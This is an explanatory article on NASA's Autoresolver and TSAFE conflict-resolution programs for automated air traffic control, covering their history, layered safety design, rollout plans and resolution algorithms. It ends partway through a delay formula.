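# Automating air traffic control: NASA's Autoresolver and TSAFE, and why human controllers remain in the loop

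## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and why NASA proposed automating it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and manages their flow into and out of airports. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides this service, and human controllers do most of the work of keeping aircraft apart. They watch aircraft on radar displays, judge which ones will come too close, and tell pilots by radio to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Starting in 2001, Heinz Erzberger and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in California designed the Advanced Airspace Concept, a system to take over this work. A computer on the ground would find conflicts, work out new routes and send them directly to the aircraft over a digital data link, without a controller approving each one.

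This design relies mainly on two programs. The Autoresolver plans conflict-free routes up to about 20 minutes ahead. TSAFE, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment, is a much smaller, independent backup for the last two or three minutes before aircraft would lose separation. Both programs apply rules and equations of flight that people wrote, and neither uses machine learning. Erzberger's *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* describes the resolver as a store of the methods and rules that controllers use. He combined it with software that computes a flight path by integrating the aircraft's equations of motion, accounting for winds and the aircraft's performance. As of December 2026, human controllers still hold the responsibility that the design would have transferred to these programs.

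### Sectors, clearances and the separation standard

The FAA has more than 14,000 controllers and handles about 44,000 flights a day, with some 5,500 aircraft in the sky at the busiest times, according to its *Air Traffic By the Numbers*. Towers control runways and the airspace close to an airport. Terminal facilities handle arrivals and departures in the wider region around large airports. Cruising flight and much of the climb and descent take place in en route airspace, which the FAA manages from 21 centres. Each centre divides its airspace into three-dimensional blocks called sectors, and a controller or small team works each sector on its own radio frequency. When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller hands it off to the next one and the pilot changes frequency.

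A pilot flies according to a clearance, which is permission to follow a stated route at a stated altitude. If a controller sees two aircraft converging at the same altitude, the controller might radio one pilot to turn 20 degrees left, and the pilot reads the instruction back. Some minutes later, the controller must remember to call again to put the aircraft back on its route. Both exchanges take up time on a frequency that every other pilot in the sector also needs.

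Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the controllers' rulebook, requires 5 nautical miles horizontally in most en route airspace and 3 in much of terminal airspace. The vertical minimum is typically 1,000 feet, according to the magazine *Flying*, so one jet may pass directly over another with that much height between them.

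A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will break the separation standard, and a loss of separation occurs when they do. Most losses of separation come nowhere near a collision, because two aircraft can pass 4 miles apart at the same altitude and still break the rule. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute, so a conflict predicted 20 minutes ahead involves aircraft about 325 miles apart, probably in different sectors. Two minutes before they lose separation, they are 37 miles apart. When they are 5 miles apart and lose separation, they are about 19 seconds from colliding.

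The FAA called a loss of separation an operational error when it held a controller responsible. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (2001) reported 764 operational errors nationwide in fiscal year 1996 and 1,154 in fiscal year 2000, a rise of 51 percent. So both safety and delay were concerns when Erzberger's group began.

Two automatic warning systems already backed up the controller. One, Conflict Alert, which control facilities have used for many years, projects each aircraft's current motion a few minutes ahead and alerts the controller if two paths come too close. The controller must then decide how to resolve the conflict.

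The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works on board the aircraft, independently of the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach with each one by dividing the distance to it by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. If the time gets too short, TCAS tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The FAA requires TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats and describes it as a last resort for when ground-based separation has failed.

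### The FAA's own plan of the 1980s

Before Erzberger, the FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) had proposed handing routine separation to a computer. The system, originally named Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts, choose the resolutions that disturbed flights least, and transmit the clearances itself. The controller would become the "manager of AERA", able to step in at any point and responsible for situations that an algorithm handled badly.

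Controllers in the crowded Northeast kept streams of traffic apart by fixed procedures, such as holding one stream low so that it could never meet another. Until shortly before the FAA's team wrote, flights from New York to Washington had to cruise at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of the preferred 24,000 to 26,000, which burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel. The team calculated that lifting the restriction on one airway would produce a potential conflict only one percent of the time. There was enough airspace, but controllers lacked the capacity to coordinate each flight individually, so they used a blanket rule that made every flight a little less efficient. The same diagnosis came back twenty years later.

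The FAA planned to build AERA in stages. *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) describes six software packages. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Nelson (2024) recalls that by 1985 the official schedule had the first AERA software working in 1993 and the most automated phase in place by 2000. Nelson worked on AERA as an engineer at MITRE, the non-profit corporation that did much of the FAA's systems engineering.

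AERA depended on a $5 billion project to develop a new generation of computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Upgrade of Air Traffic Control System Stuck in Holding Pattern* put its overrun at "$2 billion and counting", and Congress cancelled the project in 1994. Nelson knew of only one AERA function in operation by 2011, a version of the tool that checks a flight plan for conflicts.

Nelson's analysis had found that the benefits to airlines and other airspace users would well outweigh the costs, but that the FAA would save nothing. He thinks Congress looked mainly at the second result, though he admits that his colleagues never agreed on what went wrong. He also believes his team had begun to persuade controllers that supervising a computer would be better than handling every close call themselves, but this is a participant's impression thirty years later. AERA was cancelled before anyone could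 demonstrate its most automated phase, so the cancellation is weak evidence about whether a computer could have done the job.

### Advisory tools that controllers were slow to accept

NASA meanwhile took a more modest approach, led by Erzberger. He joined Ames in 1965 with a new doctorate, worked on fuel-saving flight paths during the 1970s fuel crisis, and started on air traffic control in 1973, according to the NASA release *Ames Researcher Revolutionizes Air Traffic* (2010) and Ames's own history. He became the principal architect of the Center-TRACON Automation System (CTAS), a family of programs that advise controllers at en route centers and terminal radar facilities (TRACONs) but leave every decision to them. The Traffic Management Advisor helps en route controllers schedule arrivals. The Final Approach Spacing Tool suggests a landing order and a runway for each aircraft. Other CTAS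 tools look for conflicts, find shortcuts, or plan efficient climbs and descents.

By late 2001 the FAA had put the scheduling tool into six of eight planned centres, and the Inspector General credited it with small gains in capacity. But in September 2001 the FAA stopped work on the version of the approach spacing tool it had been preparing for six terminal facilities, and the Inspector General called the tool the most difficult and disappointing part of the programme.

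Accounts of the reason differ in emphasis. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General blamed technical immaturity first. Engineers had written the software for the airspace around Dallas-Fort Worth, and every other airport had its own runways, restrictions and local practices. The office also reported that the tool "became controversial with controllers". The trade publication AIN, in *Free flight's fast slows down*, reported one complaint, that the tool could not automatically handle major changes to inbound routes during thunderstorms. This technical fault also gave controllers a reason to distrust the tool, and it would have affected them when they were busiest.

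The controllers' distrust mattered because the tools were optional and the benefits depended on nearly everyone using them. The controllers' contract also required the FAA to negotiate technology changes that affected them, which the auditors thought gave controllers something close to a veto.

In *Transforming the NAS*, a 2004 conference paper on the National Airspace System (NAS), Erzberger writes that the difficulty of building arrival tools that controllers would accept was an important motive for the research behind the Advanced Airspace Concept. This difficulty led Erzberger to question whether the tools' advice needed to pass through a controller at all, rather than to try to improve the advice.

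He reasons that an advisory tool loses precision and adds a task when a controller has to relay its advice. The tool solves an arrival problem by computing a 4D trajectory, a complete path giving the aircraft's position and altitude at each moment, which is too detailed to read out over the radio. So it reduces the trajectory to a few short instructions, which the controller reads from a screen, decides whether to accept, and speaks to the pilot at the right time. When controllers at Dallas-Fort Worth tried the approach spacing tool on live traffic, their own ratings of workload did not change significantly. With a data link, the ground computer could send the whole trajectory to the aircraft's flight management computer, and controllers would not have to relay the advice. The system would then no longer depend on controllers liking the advice, though someone would still have to trust it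 enough to let it act.

### The capacity argument

Erzberger had sketched the alternative by about 2000 in a set of slides titled *A Vision of the Future ATM System* (ATM means air traffic management). He proposed that sector controllers be "liberated" from responsibility for separation and "promoted" to oversee much larger areas. He hoped to evaluate a prototype in high-altitude airspace in 2015, install the system in dense en route airspace in 2017 and reach the busiest terminal areas in 2020. His list of development challenges began with acceptance by operators, controllers and the public. The first papers on the Advanced Airspace Concept followed in 2001 and 2002.

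The 2004 paper, which gives the full case for automation, starts from a forecast that demand would at least double by 2020. A preliminary study had found that en route airspace could hold several times as many aircraft if the separation standard were the only limit. The binding limit was therefore the controller, who can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector. Erzberger does not derive that number, but the argument holds as long as training and better displays cannot double it.

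If one controller can watch 15 aircraft, the natural response to more traffic is to split the sector in two and add a controller. The FAA had done this for years, but Erzberger thought the approach had reached diminishing returns in places like the Northeast. Sectors have a minimum size because a controller needs room to turn an aircraft away from trouble. Each split also gives the controllers on both sides more work at the new boundary, since the separation rules require an en route controller to keep aircraft at least 2.5 miles from a neighbour's airspace unless the two controllers have coordinated.

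Advisory tools were the other option. By 2004 Erzberger had spent much of his career on them, and he judged that they might bring small gains but fell "far short of being able to double the capacity". They help a controller decide, but the controller still has to monitor every aircraft and speak every instruction, so the limit on capacity stays roughly the same. The remaining option was to fully automate the monitoring and the routine instructions. Erzberger expected a mature system to raise capacity by 100 to 200 percent, let one sector replace three to five, and cut operational errors by 90 percent. The early version, in airspace shared with aircraft that lacked the data link, would raise capacity by 30 percent at most.

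This is a coherent account of en route airspace, and it matches what the FAA's own team had concluded in 1981 from different examples. Two of the claims it relies on are weaker. One is the forecast that traffic would double, which did not happen. The FAA (2026) counted just over 17 million flights in 2025 and called it the busiest year in more than 15 years, so traffic in some earlier year was at least comparable.

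The other is the step from en route capacity to the delays that passengers notice, because automating separation would have relieved one bottleneck among several. In the summer of 2000 airlines delayed or cancelled more than one flight in four. The Inspector General's list of remedies included new runways, satellite navigation, redesigned airspace and possibly higher charges at peak hours. Erzberger expected his system, if adapted to approach control, to raise landing rates by about 25 percent, which would be useful but far short of doubling them.

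In 1981 the FAA was willing to consider a computer that issued clearances by itself, but by 2004, as Erzberger acknowledged, its upgrade plans did not include letting ground software send separation-critical instructions to aircraft without a controller's explicit approval. He left that decision to the FAA and airspace users, to be made after research had shown whether the concept was feasible and safe.

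## The three layers of the Advanced Airspace Concept

A computer that sends instructions to aircraft without a controller's approval will sometimes miss a conflict or fail to solve one it finds. Erzberger's design therefore has three layers. The Autoresolver should handle nearly all conflicts, TSAFE should handle those that remain a minute or two before a loss of separation, and TCAS should handle those that remain seconds before a collision. If all three fail, the pilots have to see and avoid the other aircraft themselves. *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, Thipphavong's NASA study of the design, counts this as a final layer.

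The design's name changed over the years. Erzberger's first paper, in 2001, called it the Automated Airspace Concept. By May 2002 it had become the Advanced Airspace Concept, in a talk that NASA's *Virtual Airspace Modeling and Simulation (VAMS) Project First Technical Interchange Meeting* (2002) summarises. The 2006 paper went back to "Automated", and Erzberger and Heere's *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* (2008) uses both names. The abbreviation is AAC throughout, and the design is essentially the same.

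The main program was called the Automated Airspace Computer System in 2002, the Automated Trajectory Server in 2004, and the Autoresolver by 2008. Its functions also changed slightly. The 2004 server both detects and resolves conflicts. *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM* (Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu, 2010) describes an Autoresolver that gets its list of conflicts from a separate program, a conflict probe.

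### One conflict, from detection to solution

Suppose two jets with data link are cruising at the same altitude on routes that cross. Each time the radar updates, about every 12 seconds, the ground system compares the predicted paths of all the aircraft in its airspace. The two jets may appear on its list of conflicts some 20 minutes before they would lose separation. The system sorts the list by time to first loss (the time left before the predicted loss of separation), shortest first.

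In Erzberger's 2006 paper, the Autoresolver starts work on a predicted conflict between two cruising jets 8 minutes ahead, because earlier studies had found predictions accurate enough by then. Predictions made further ahead are more likely to be false alarms, and moving an aircraft for a false alarm wastes fuel and time. However, the program may start up to 20 minutes ahead for arrivals converging on the same entry point to a terminal area.

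At 8 minutes the Autoresolver searches for a change of altitude, route or speed for one of the two jets. The new path must resolve the original conflict, stay clear of all other traffic for a set period (12 minutes in the 2006 simulations) and lead back to the original flight plan. The ground system sends this trajectory to the aircraft by data link, and replaces the old trajectory in its database only after the pilot replies "will comply". The exchange should normally take less than 2 minutes. If less than 2 minutes remain before the loss of separation, the message carries the highest urgency marking.

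The reply matters because every later check depends on the database. If a pilot turned while the database still held the old route, the system would check other aircraft against a path nobody was flying. Erzberger's 2004 paper therefore lets no change take effect until the ground system has approved it, even if a pilot or controller proposed it. The paper also requires the stored trajectories to stay free of conflicts for at least the next 5 minutes, and more typically 10. In a breakdown, aircraft could then continue for some minutes along paths the system had already found clear.

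Pilots could start the exchange themselves, for example to avoid turbulence or save fuel. The system would approve the request, or change it as little as possible and send it back. A pilot who rejected every alternative would keep flying the existing route.

The 2004 paper describes two storm fronts with a narrow gap between them. Controllers might close a large block of airspace in such weather. In Erzberger's example, two pilots instead request routes through the gap at nearly the same time. The program finds that the routes conflict with each other and with a third aircraft beyond the storm, and shifts them just enough to remove the conflicts. It also limits the number of flights in the gap so that traffic stays manageable if several aircraft unexpectedly leave their routes.

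### When a step fails

The Autoresolver may find no solution at 8 minutes because every manoeuvre it tries would conflict with other traffic. In the 2006 version, it tries again each time the remaining time falls by another 2 minutes. When between 1 and 2 minutes remain, it makes a last attempt, this time accepting a path that stays clear for only 5 minutes. If that fails too, it passes the conflict to TSAFE.

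TSAFE runs in parallel with the Autoresolver, even before this handover, and checks for conflicts about 3 minutes ahead. It can therefore catch conflicts that the Autoresolver never detected, such as one that arises when an aircraft suddenly leaves its planned path. In the 2004 design, TSAFE withholds its own solution while the Autoresolver is still searching for one. With a minute or two left, it sends the pilot an instruction to climb or descend to a stated altitude, or to turn to a stated heading.

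A TSAFE instruction is designed only to keep the aircraft clear for about 4 minutes, and it includes no path back to the flight plan. The Autoresolver is supposed to use that time to work out a full solution. If it cannot, TSAFE renews its instruction before the time runs out. NASA's summary of the 2002 talk gives the aim as about 3 minutes of clear flight, during which a controller, or alternatively the main system, could take over.

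The papers give less detail on what happens if a pilot never answers. The 2004 rule implies that the old trajectory stays in the database and the conflict stays on the list, to be solved again or left to TSAFE. In case the data link failed, Erzberger wanted a slower but more reliable second link as a backup, and by 2010 he and his colleagues wanted a separate link for each program. If an aircraft loses its link altogether, a controller takes responsibility for it and uses voice radio.

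If both ground programs have failed, TCAS acts when it predicts a collision within roughly 20 to 35 seconds. TCAS measures the time to collision, whereas the other two programs measure the time to loss of separation, so the gap between TSAFE and TCAS depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. Two jets meeting head-on at 480 knots each would collide only about 19 seconds after losing separation. If TSAFE sent them an instruction one minute before the loss of separation, a TCAS instruction could follow about 44 seconds later, while the jets were still more than 5 miles apart. When one jet slowly overtakes another, they can be closer than 5 miles for minutes before TCAS acts.

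The papers give different times for each layer. Those for the Autoresolver and TSAFE count back from the predicted loss of separation.

| Paper | Autoresolver | TSAFE | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erzberger, 2004 | Detects up to 20 minutes ahead; resolves down to 1 minute | Looks 3 to 4 minutes ahead; acts at about 1 to 2 minutes | – |
| Erzberger, 2006 | Detects up to 20 minutes ahead; starts on en route conflicts at 8 minutes | Takes over after a last attempt at 1 to 2 minutes | – |
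| Erzberger and Heere, 2008 | About 2 to 30 minutes | Under 2 minutes; acts without the controller under 1 minute | About 20 to 35 seconds before a collision |
| Erzberger and colleagues, 2010 | About 2 to 20 minutes | Under 2 minutes in the text, 0 to 3 in the diagram | Under 1 minute |

Much of the difference between the papers' time figures comes from what each paper measures. TSAFE can look 3 minutes ahead but wait to issue its instruction until 1 minute remains. Erzberger and Heere also describe their one- and two-minute figures as estimates to be settled by real-time simulation, and would halve them near airports.

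### Why the backup had to be small and separate

Erzberger did not think one program could be made reliable enough to need no backup on the ground. The 2004 paper explains that before software acts on its own in a safety-critical job, engineers have to establish rigorously how reliable it is and where its limits lie. He expected the mature main program to contain more than a million lines of code, and he judged that nobody could do this for code so large and complex. The 2002 summary calls the main system "too complex to verify" and adds that it might meet problems it was not designed to solve.

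Erzberger proposed duplicating only the safety-critical functions in a second program, TSAFE. It must predict whether two aircraft will come too close in the next few minutes, and find a turn or change of altitude that would prevent it. It can ignore arrival schedules, fuel and the best way back to the flight plan. He estimated that TSAFE would take about 20,000 lines of code, at most a fiftieth of the main program, which is short enough that engineers could hope to verify it to the standard required for certification. TSAFE would run on its own computers and share no software with the main program, so a bug in one should not disable the other.

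This can work because TSAFE only needs to check where the aircraft are going, not the Autoresolver's reasoning. A bad instruction from the Autoresolver would show up as a conflict in the last few minutes, just as a pilot's mistake would. *TSAFE*, Dennis's graduate thesis at MIT, treats the program as a "trusted computing base", a computer-security term for the small part of a system that has to be correct for the whole to be safe.

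The argument is good, but the main program would still have to work almost all the time, even though nobody could prove that its million lines of code would do so. TSAFE's solutions last only a few minutes, and many of them at once in crowded airspace could be hard to manage, so Erzberger required the main program to be robust enough that TSAFE would seldom have to act. He left open exactly when control should switch from one program to the other, which he called a crucial design issue.

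TSAFE's independence was also still a plan at this stage. In 2002 and 2004 the experimental TSAFE software ran inside CTAS, NASA's family of advisory tools, and the figure of 20,000 lines was an estimate for an unfinished program. Even on separate computers, TSAFE and the Autoresolver would share a weakness because, as Thipphavong notes, they rely on the same data.

### What controllers would still do

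Controllers would no longer be responsible for keeping equipped aircraft apart. They would still separate aircraft without data link, giving instructions by voice, and would take over any aircraft whose link or on-board systems had failed. They would also continue to handle emergencies and special requests from pilots. Erzberger expected them to spend the time saved on longer-range work, such as managing traffic flow and rerouting streams of aircraft around bad weather.

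Controllers would need the computer's approval even for that work. To reroute an equipped aircraft, a controller would enter the change in a planning tool, and the ground system would check it for conflicts before sending it. This reverses the roles in the advisory tools, where the controller approves changes proposed by the computer.

A controller could fairly easily take back one aircraft, but not a whole sector. In Erzberger's slides of about 2000, one "airspace controller" manages a super-sector made of several ordinary sectors. If three to five sectors of 15 aircraft each merged and traffic doubled or tripled, as the 2004 paper predicts, that controller would have 90 to 225 aircraft at once, far more than anyone could separate by radio. The slides allow automated airspace to return to conventional control, but only when demand is low. In busy periods, protection against a general failure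 would have to come from TSAFE and the few minutes of clear flight already built into each trajectory.

Some work would move to the cockpit. Under the 2002 summary, pilots would also replan routes and monitor TSAFE alerts. The summary warns that the system would have to filter out unnecessary alerts to keep their workload down.

### The proposed steps of introduction

Erzberger expected the FAA to move to the new system gradually. In the 2004 paper, the transition starts with route changes that could not interfere with the controller's work. The ground system would send a change only if it began at least about 6 minutes later, beyond the period in which the controller was actively separating traffic. The controller would see a message about it and have time to cancel it. Alternatively, the change could wait until the aircraft had passed to the next sector.

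Controllers would still be responsible for separation during this step, so it would reduce their workload only slightly and add little capacity. Its purpose was to give controllers and pilots experience with routes that came straight from a computer.

The next step would transfer responsibility for keeping aircraft apart to the Autoresolver and TSAFE in part of the airspace. At one or more en route centres, all the airspace above a chosen altitude, for example about 37,000 feet, would become one super-sector under their control. This is a sensible place to begin because most traffic that high is in level cruise and so easier to predict. Controllers would use ordinary procedures to move aircraft in and out of the super-sector, and would decide whether to admit aircraft without data link.

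Finally, the system would extend to all airspace above 10,000 feet and to arrival and departure corridors at selected large airports. The FAA could still restrict it at this stage, for instance by allowing it to issue only altitude changes or by letting each sector controller decide when to hand an aircraft over to the automation.

Erzberger based the plan on the assumptions that the FAA would install its new en route computer system in about 2010 and that a significant share of airliners would have a data link connected to their flight management computers by about 2012.

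By 2010 he and his colleagues had revised the order and offered two ways to begin. One was to introduce TSAFE first, using the data link in transponders that airliners already carried. TSAFE would take over short-range conflicts while controllers managed the rest of the traffic much as before. Erzberger and Heere had worked out this arrangement two years earlier.

The other path was to give controllers the Autoresolver as an advisory tool and let them send its solutions by data link. Automatic sending would follow, first at high altitude, and the two programs would operate as one system only after each had been proven in use. This path starts with the kind of tool that Erzberger had thought inadequate in 2004, although the data link means controllers would not have to read each solution aloud.

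### The gains Erzberger forecast in 2004

The 2004 paper compares an initial version of the system with a mature one. The paper's figures are forecasts made before anyone had built and tested the complete system.

| | Initial system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Mixed, with and without data link | Mostly equipped |
| On-board navigation | Current standards | Able to follow a 4D trajectory |
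| Sectors | Similar to existing ones, moderately enlarged | 3 to 5 existing sectors combined |
| Controller productivity | 10 to 30 percent higher | More than 100 percent higher |
| Airspace capacity | 0 to 30 percent higher | 100 to 200 percent higher |
| Operational errors | 50 percent fewer | 90 percent fewer |

The capacity forecast has some support from a study of the airspace around Cleveland, which Erzberger described in 2002. The researchers took recorded traffic from busy sectors and added copies of the flights, removing a copy as soon as it came into conflict. Even in the worst case, the airspace held more than twice the original traffic under the existing separation standard. Erzberger called the estimate conservative because the researchers did not try to steer the copies out of conflict. But the study left out controller workload, and it did not show how much of this capacity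 a working system could use, given prediction errors and storms.

Erzberger derived the 50 percent safety figure from TSAFE's better performance than Conflict Alert and from the communication errors that a data link should prevent. The 90 percent figure came from a preliminary analysis of collision risk, and he wrote that nobody could say definitively how safe the system would be until it had been developed and tested further.

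Operational errors are also an awkward measure of safety, because they include only losses of separation blamed on a controller. In the mature system, controllers would not be responsible for most aircraft, so the count would fall even if the software lost separation as often as people had. Erzberger used the error rate to measure safety, which makes sense only if it also includes the software's failures.

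Nearly all the large gains come from the mature system, which needs most aircraft to carry a data link and new navigation equipment. With a mix of equipped and unequipped aircraft, the extra capacity could be zero. Airlines would have to pay for much of the equipment before they saw most of the benefit.

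## How the Autoresolver resolves a conflict

The Autoresolver works by trial and error. It picks a simple manoeuvre for one of the two aircraft, computes the resulting path, and checks that path against all other traffic. If the path fails, the program tries the next manoeuvre on a ranked list. Erzberger set out this procedure in 2006. Later versions kept it but changed how the program chooses among the manoeuvres that pass.

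### Why detection and resolution are separate

The Autoresolver's design uses separate programs to detect and resolve conflicts. One program checks whether the predicted paths of two aircraft will break the separation standard. If they will, another chooses among the manoeuvres that would prevent it. There are usually several, and some cause more delay than others. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), which applies machine learning to the same task, identifies this split as a defining feature of the Autoresolver.

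The conflict detector supplies the conflict to be resolved, then tests each solution the Autoresolver proposes. The Autoresolver can therefore use quick, approximate formulas, because the detector will reject any manoeuvre that does not work. Separating the two also makes the parts replaceable. Erzberger and colleagues ran the Autoresolver with three different programs for computing flight paths.

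The Autoresolver wastes some computation because it designs each manoeuvre to resolve only the original conflict, and a path that conflicts with a third aircraft is not ruled out until the detector checks it. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes a planner that tests for conflicts while it builds the route. It compares each new segment with the segments that other aircraft will fly during the same period, and rejects any that would come too close. The Autoresolver has to compute a complete path before testing it, but that path already accounts for wind and for how fast the aircraft can climb.

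The test also relies on the same predictions as the proposal. If the wind forecast is wrong, the detector may approve a path that leads too close to another aircraft, and more trials using the same forecast would not reveal the error.

### Ranking the aircraft and the manoeuvres

For each conflict, the detector reports the two aircraft, their flight plans, and the time until they first lose separation. It gives their positions, altitudes and speeds both now and at the predicted loss of separation. It also lists secondary conflicts further along either route, which the solution must also resolve if they fall within a set time. Users can add constraints, such as ruling out turns towards a storm or exempting an aircraft that is already descending close to its airport.

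A rule base called the Resolution Aircraft and Maneuver Selector then matches the conflict to a type. Erzberger's paper lists 12 main types, distinguished mostly by whether each aircraft is climbing, cruising or arriving. Eight involve at least one arrival, meaning an aircraft within 200 nautical miles or 20 minutes of its arrival fix. An arrival fix is the point where traffic enters the airspace around an airport, typically about 30 miles from the airport.

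The type determines which aircraft should move first and how. The table shows the order for six of the types. A path stretch is a detour that delays an aircraft's arrival by a chosen amount.

| Conflict | Tried first | Tried next |
|---|---|---|
| Two cruising aircraft on widely different courses | The aircraft farther from the airspace boundary or from its descent changes altitude | The other changes altitude; turns and speed changes follow |
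| One cruising, one climbing | The climbing aircraft levels off for a while | The cruising aircraft changes altitude, then flies a path stretch |
| Two climbing | The lower aircraft levels off for a while | The higher one levels off; then the lower one flies a path stretch |
| One cruising, one descending arrival | The cruising aircraft changes altitude, then flies a path stretch | The arrival flies a path stretch |
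| Two cruising arrivals, same fix | The leading aircraft speeds up | The trailing aircraft slows down |
| Two descending arrivals, same fix | The trailing aircraft flies a path stretch | The leading aircraft flies a path stretch |

Many of these rules come from controllers, but some do not. When Erzberger tested heavier traffic and longer look-ahead times than controllers were used to, he found conflicts that none of their usual methods fit and had to write new rules. The program therefore uses controllers' methods in familiar situations but depends more on its designers' analysis in the dense traffic that motivated the project.

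The Autoresolver manoeuvres only one of the two aircraft at a time. Moving both can be more efficient, but Erzberger left this out because it is harder to implement. Mallard, a more recent program described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), solves the earliest conflict with complementary actions for the two aircraft, then simulates the whole airspace again before turning to the next conflict. It also looks for conflicts that would arise if the controller lost radio contact with every aircraft in the sector.

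For most conflicts that don't involve an arriving aircraft, the Autoresolver tries altitude changes for both aircraft before it turns either one. Erzberger chose this order because in fast-time simulations it produced clearly lower average delays than a horizontal-first rule. The separation standard helps explain the result, since aircraft must be either 1,000 feet apart vertically (about a sixth of a nautical mile) or 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. Controllers vary in which kind of manoeuvre they prefer, but the program applies the same order every time unless a user switches it to horizontal-first. Aircraft already descending to an arrival fix get only horizontal manoeuvres.

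Two jets cruising on crossing routes have the following list, in order:

| Aircraft | Trial manoeuvres | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up by one or two flight levels, down by one to three | 5 |
| B | The same altitude changes | 5 |
| A | Path stretches: 4 delays, 2 turn directions, 4 angles | 32 |
| B | The same path stretches | 32 |
| A | Up to 3 speed increases and 3 decreases | 6 |
| B | The same speed changes | 6 |

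The manoeuvres total 86, but the 2006 program stops at the first one that passes. It usually needs fewer than five trials when at least one aircraft is not an arrival. The list for two cruising arrivals heading for the same fix is longer, with up to 98 manoeuvres, and the program may try almost all of them when too many aircraft are converging on the fix.

Within each group, the program generally starts with the smallest departure from the original path and increases it step by step. This keeps delays down and makes the instructions easier for pilots to accept, but the result may not be the best available. If a small altitude change works, the program never checks whether a turn would have caused less delay.

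### From a simple manoeuvre to a path the aircraft can fly

The ranked list contains only general instructions, such as "aircraft A, change altitude". A component called the Resolution Maneuver Generator fills in the numbers. For a jet cruising at 35,000 feet, it might choose a climb to 36,000 feet and a time to come back down. The aircraft starts to return about one minute after the original conflict would have ended. If the detector predicted that two jets would be too close between 8 and 9.5 minutes from now, the jet that climbed would begin its return after 10.5 minutes.

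The generator also allows about half a minute for the pilot to react. If the other aircraft is climbing or descending at the time of the predicted loss of separation, the smallest altitude change doubles to 2,000 feet, because that aircraft's altitude is harder to predict.

A climbing aircraft levels off below the conflict and resumes its climb once the other aircraft has passed. When the conflict is near the top of the climb, the program also tests a slower continuous climb, for example at half the usual rate. Controllers sometimes use the slower climb because it means less work for them and the pilot.

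The result is only a rough flight path. A trajectory engine, which Erzberger calls the 4D trajectory synthesizer, turns it into a full prediction of position, altitude and time. The engine treats the aircraft as a point with mass and calculates how the forces on it change its motion. The aircraft's acceleration along the flight path, for instance, is thrust minus drag, divided by mass, minus the part of gravity that acts against a climb. The engine adds up these changes over many small time steps to calculate the path.

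The calculation needs thrust and drag models for each type of aircraft. As Zhao and Slattery describe for NASA's advisory tools, its other inputs include the route's waypoints, the aircraft's current state from radar, and atmospheric measurements. Two aircraft told to climb to the same level can therefore have quite different predicted paths.

If the engine cannot produce a path, for example because the new altitude is above the aircraft's ceiling, it reports the reason and the generator moves on to the next manoeuvre. Otherwise, the detector compares the complete path with the predicted paths of all other aircraft in the airspace.

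This check is needed partly because the generator's approximations may have left the original conflict unsolved. Erzberger and Heere note, for example, that some of its turn calculations assume an aircraft can change heading instantly. The engine then adds the real turn, which takes time and carries the aircraft further forward. That correction usually works several minutes before a conflict but becomes unreliable in roughly the last two, which is one reason TSAFE has its own method. The check also catches secondary conflicts, including any the new path would create.

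The program uses the reason a trial failed to help choose the next one. Suppose a jet at 35,000 feet would conflict with a third aircraft while climbing to 36,000. Any higher climb would pass through the same place, so the program skips 37,000 feet and tries a descent. If the climb is clear but the jet would come back down too soon, the program keeps 36,000 feet and delays the return, up to a time limit.

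### When the search starts and how far ahead it looks

The 8-minute starting point for ordinary en route conflicts reflects how uncertainty grows with look-ahead time, but waiting too long leaves fewer options and requires larger manoeuvres. Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, modelled the errors in two predicted paths as normally distributed to estimate the probability that a predicted conflict would occur.

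An accepted path must stay free of conflicts for 12 minutes. If the requirement were shorter than 8 minutes, the program could put an aircraft on a path to another conflict that already needed solving. With 12 minutes, if the predictions hold, the aircraft has at least 4 minutes before any new conflict reaches the 8-minute threshold. A longer requirement would avoid more repeated manoeuvres, but the new path would be harder to find because it would have to avoid more aircraft.

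If every manoeuvre fails, the Autoresolver tries again every 2 minutes until it hands the conflict over to TSAFE. A retry can still succeed because the traffic has moved and the predictions are newer. For two arrivals converging on one fix, the starting time and the conflict-free period both extend to when the first aircraft crosses the fix, up to 20 minutes ahead.

### Turning just enough to pass at a safe distance

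The Autoresolver has two ways to calculate a turn. One uses a geometric construction around a separation circle to find the heading that makes the aircraft pass each other at a chosen distance. The other, called the path stretch, finds a turn that delays an aircraft by a chosen amount.

The separation-circle method treats one aircraft in the conflict as stationary and uses the other's motion relative to it. Suppose jet A is flying north and jet B is flying west, both at 480 knots and at the same altitude. B is now 64 nautical miles east and 67 nautical miles north of A. Subtracting A's velocity from B's shows that, relative to A, B moves southwest in a straight line at about 679 knots.

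A circle with a radius of 5 miles around A marks the required separation. B's line passes 2.1 miles from A, so it cuts through the circle, and the jets will lose separation. Dividing the distance along this line from B to the circle by B's apparent speed gives the time to first loss, about 7.8 minutes.

To resolve the conflict, B has to turn until its line is tangent to the circle, which the program enlarges to 7 miles to allow for errors. In this example, B could turn right by about 6 degrees and pass further ahead of A, or turn left by about 11 degrees and pass behind it. The left turn is larger because B is already on course to pass slightly in front of A.

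A could turn instead, so the method normally produces four usable solutions, two for each aircraft. The program ranks them by delay and sends the one with the least to the trajectory engine. If the point where the aircraft rejoins its route is far away, the delay is approximately

*delay = t (1 − cos φ)*

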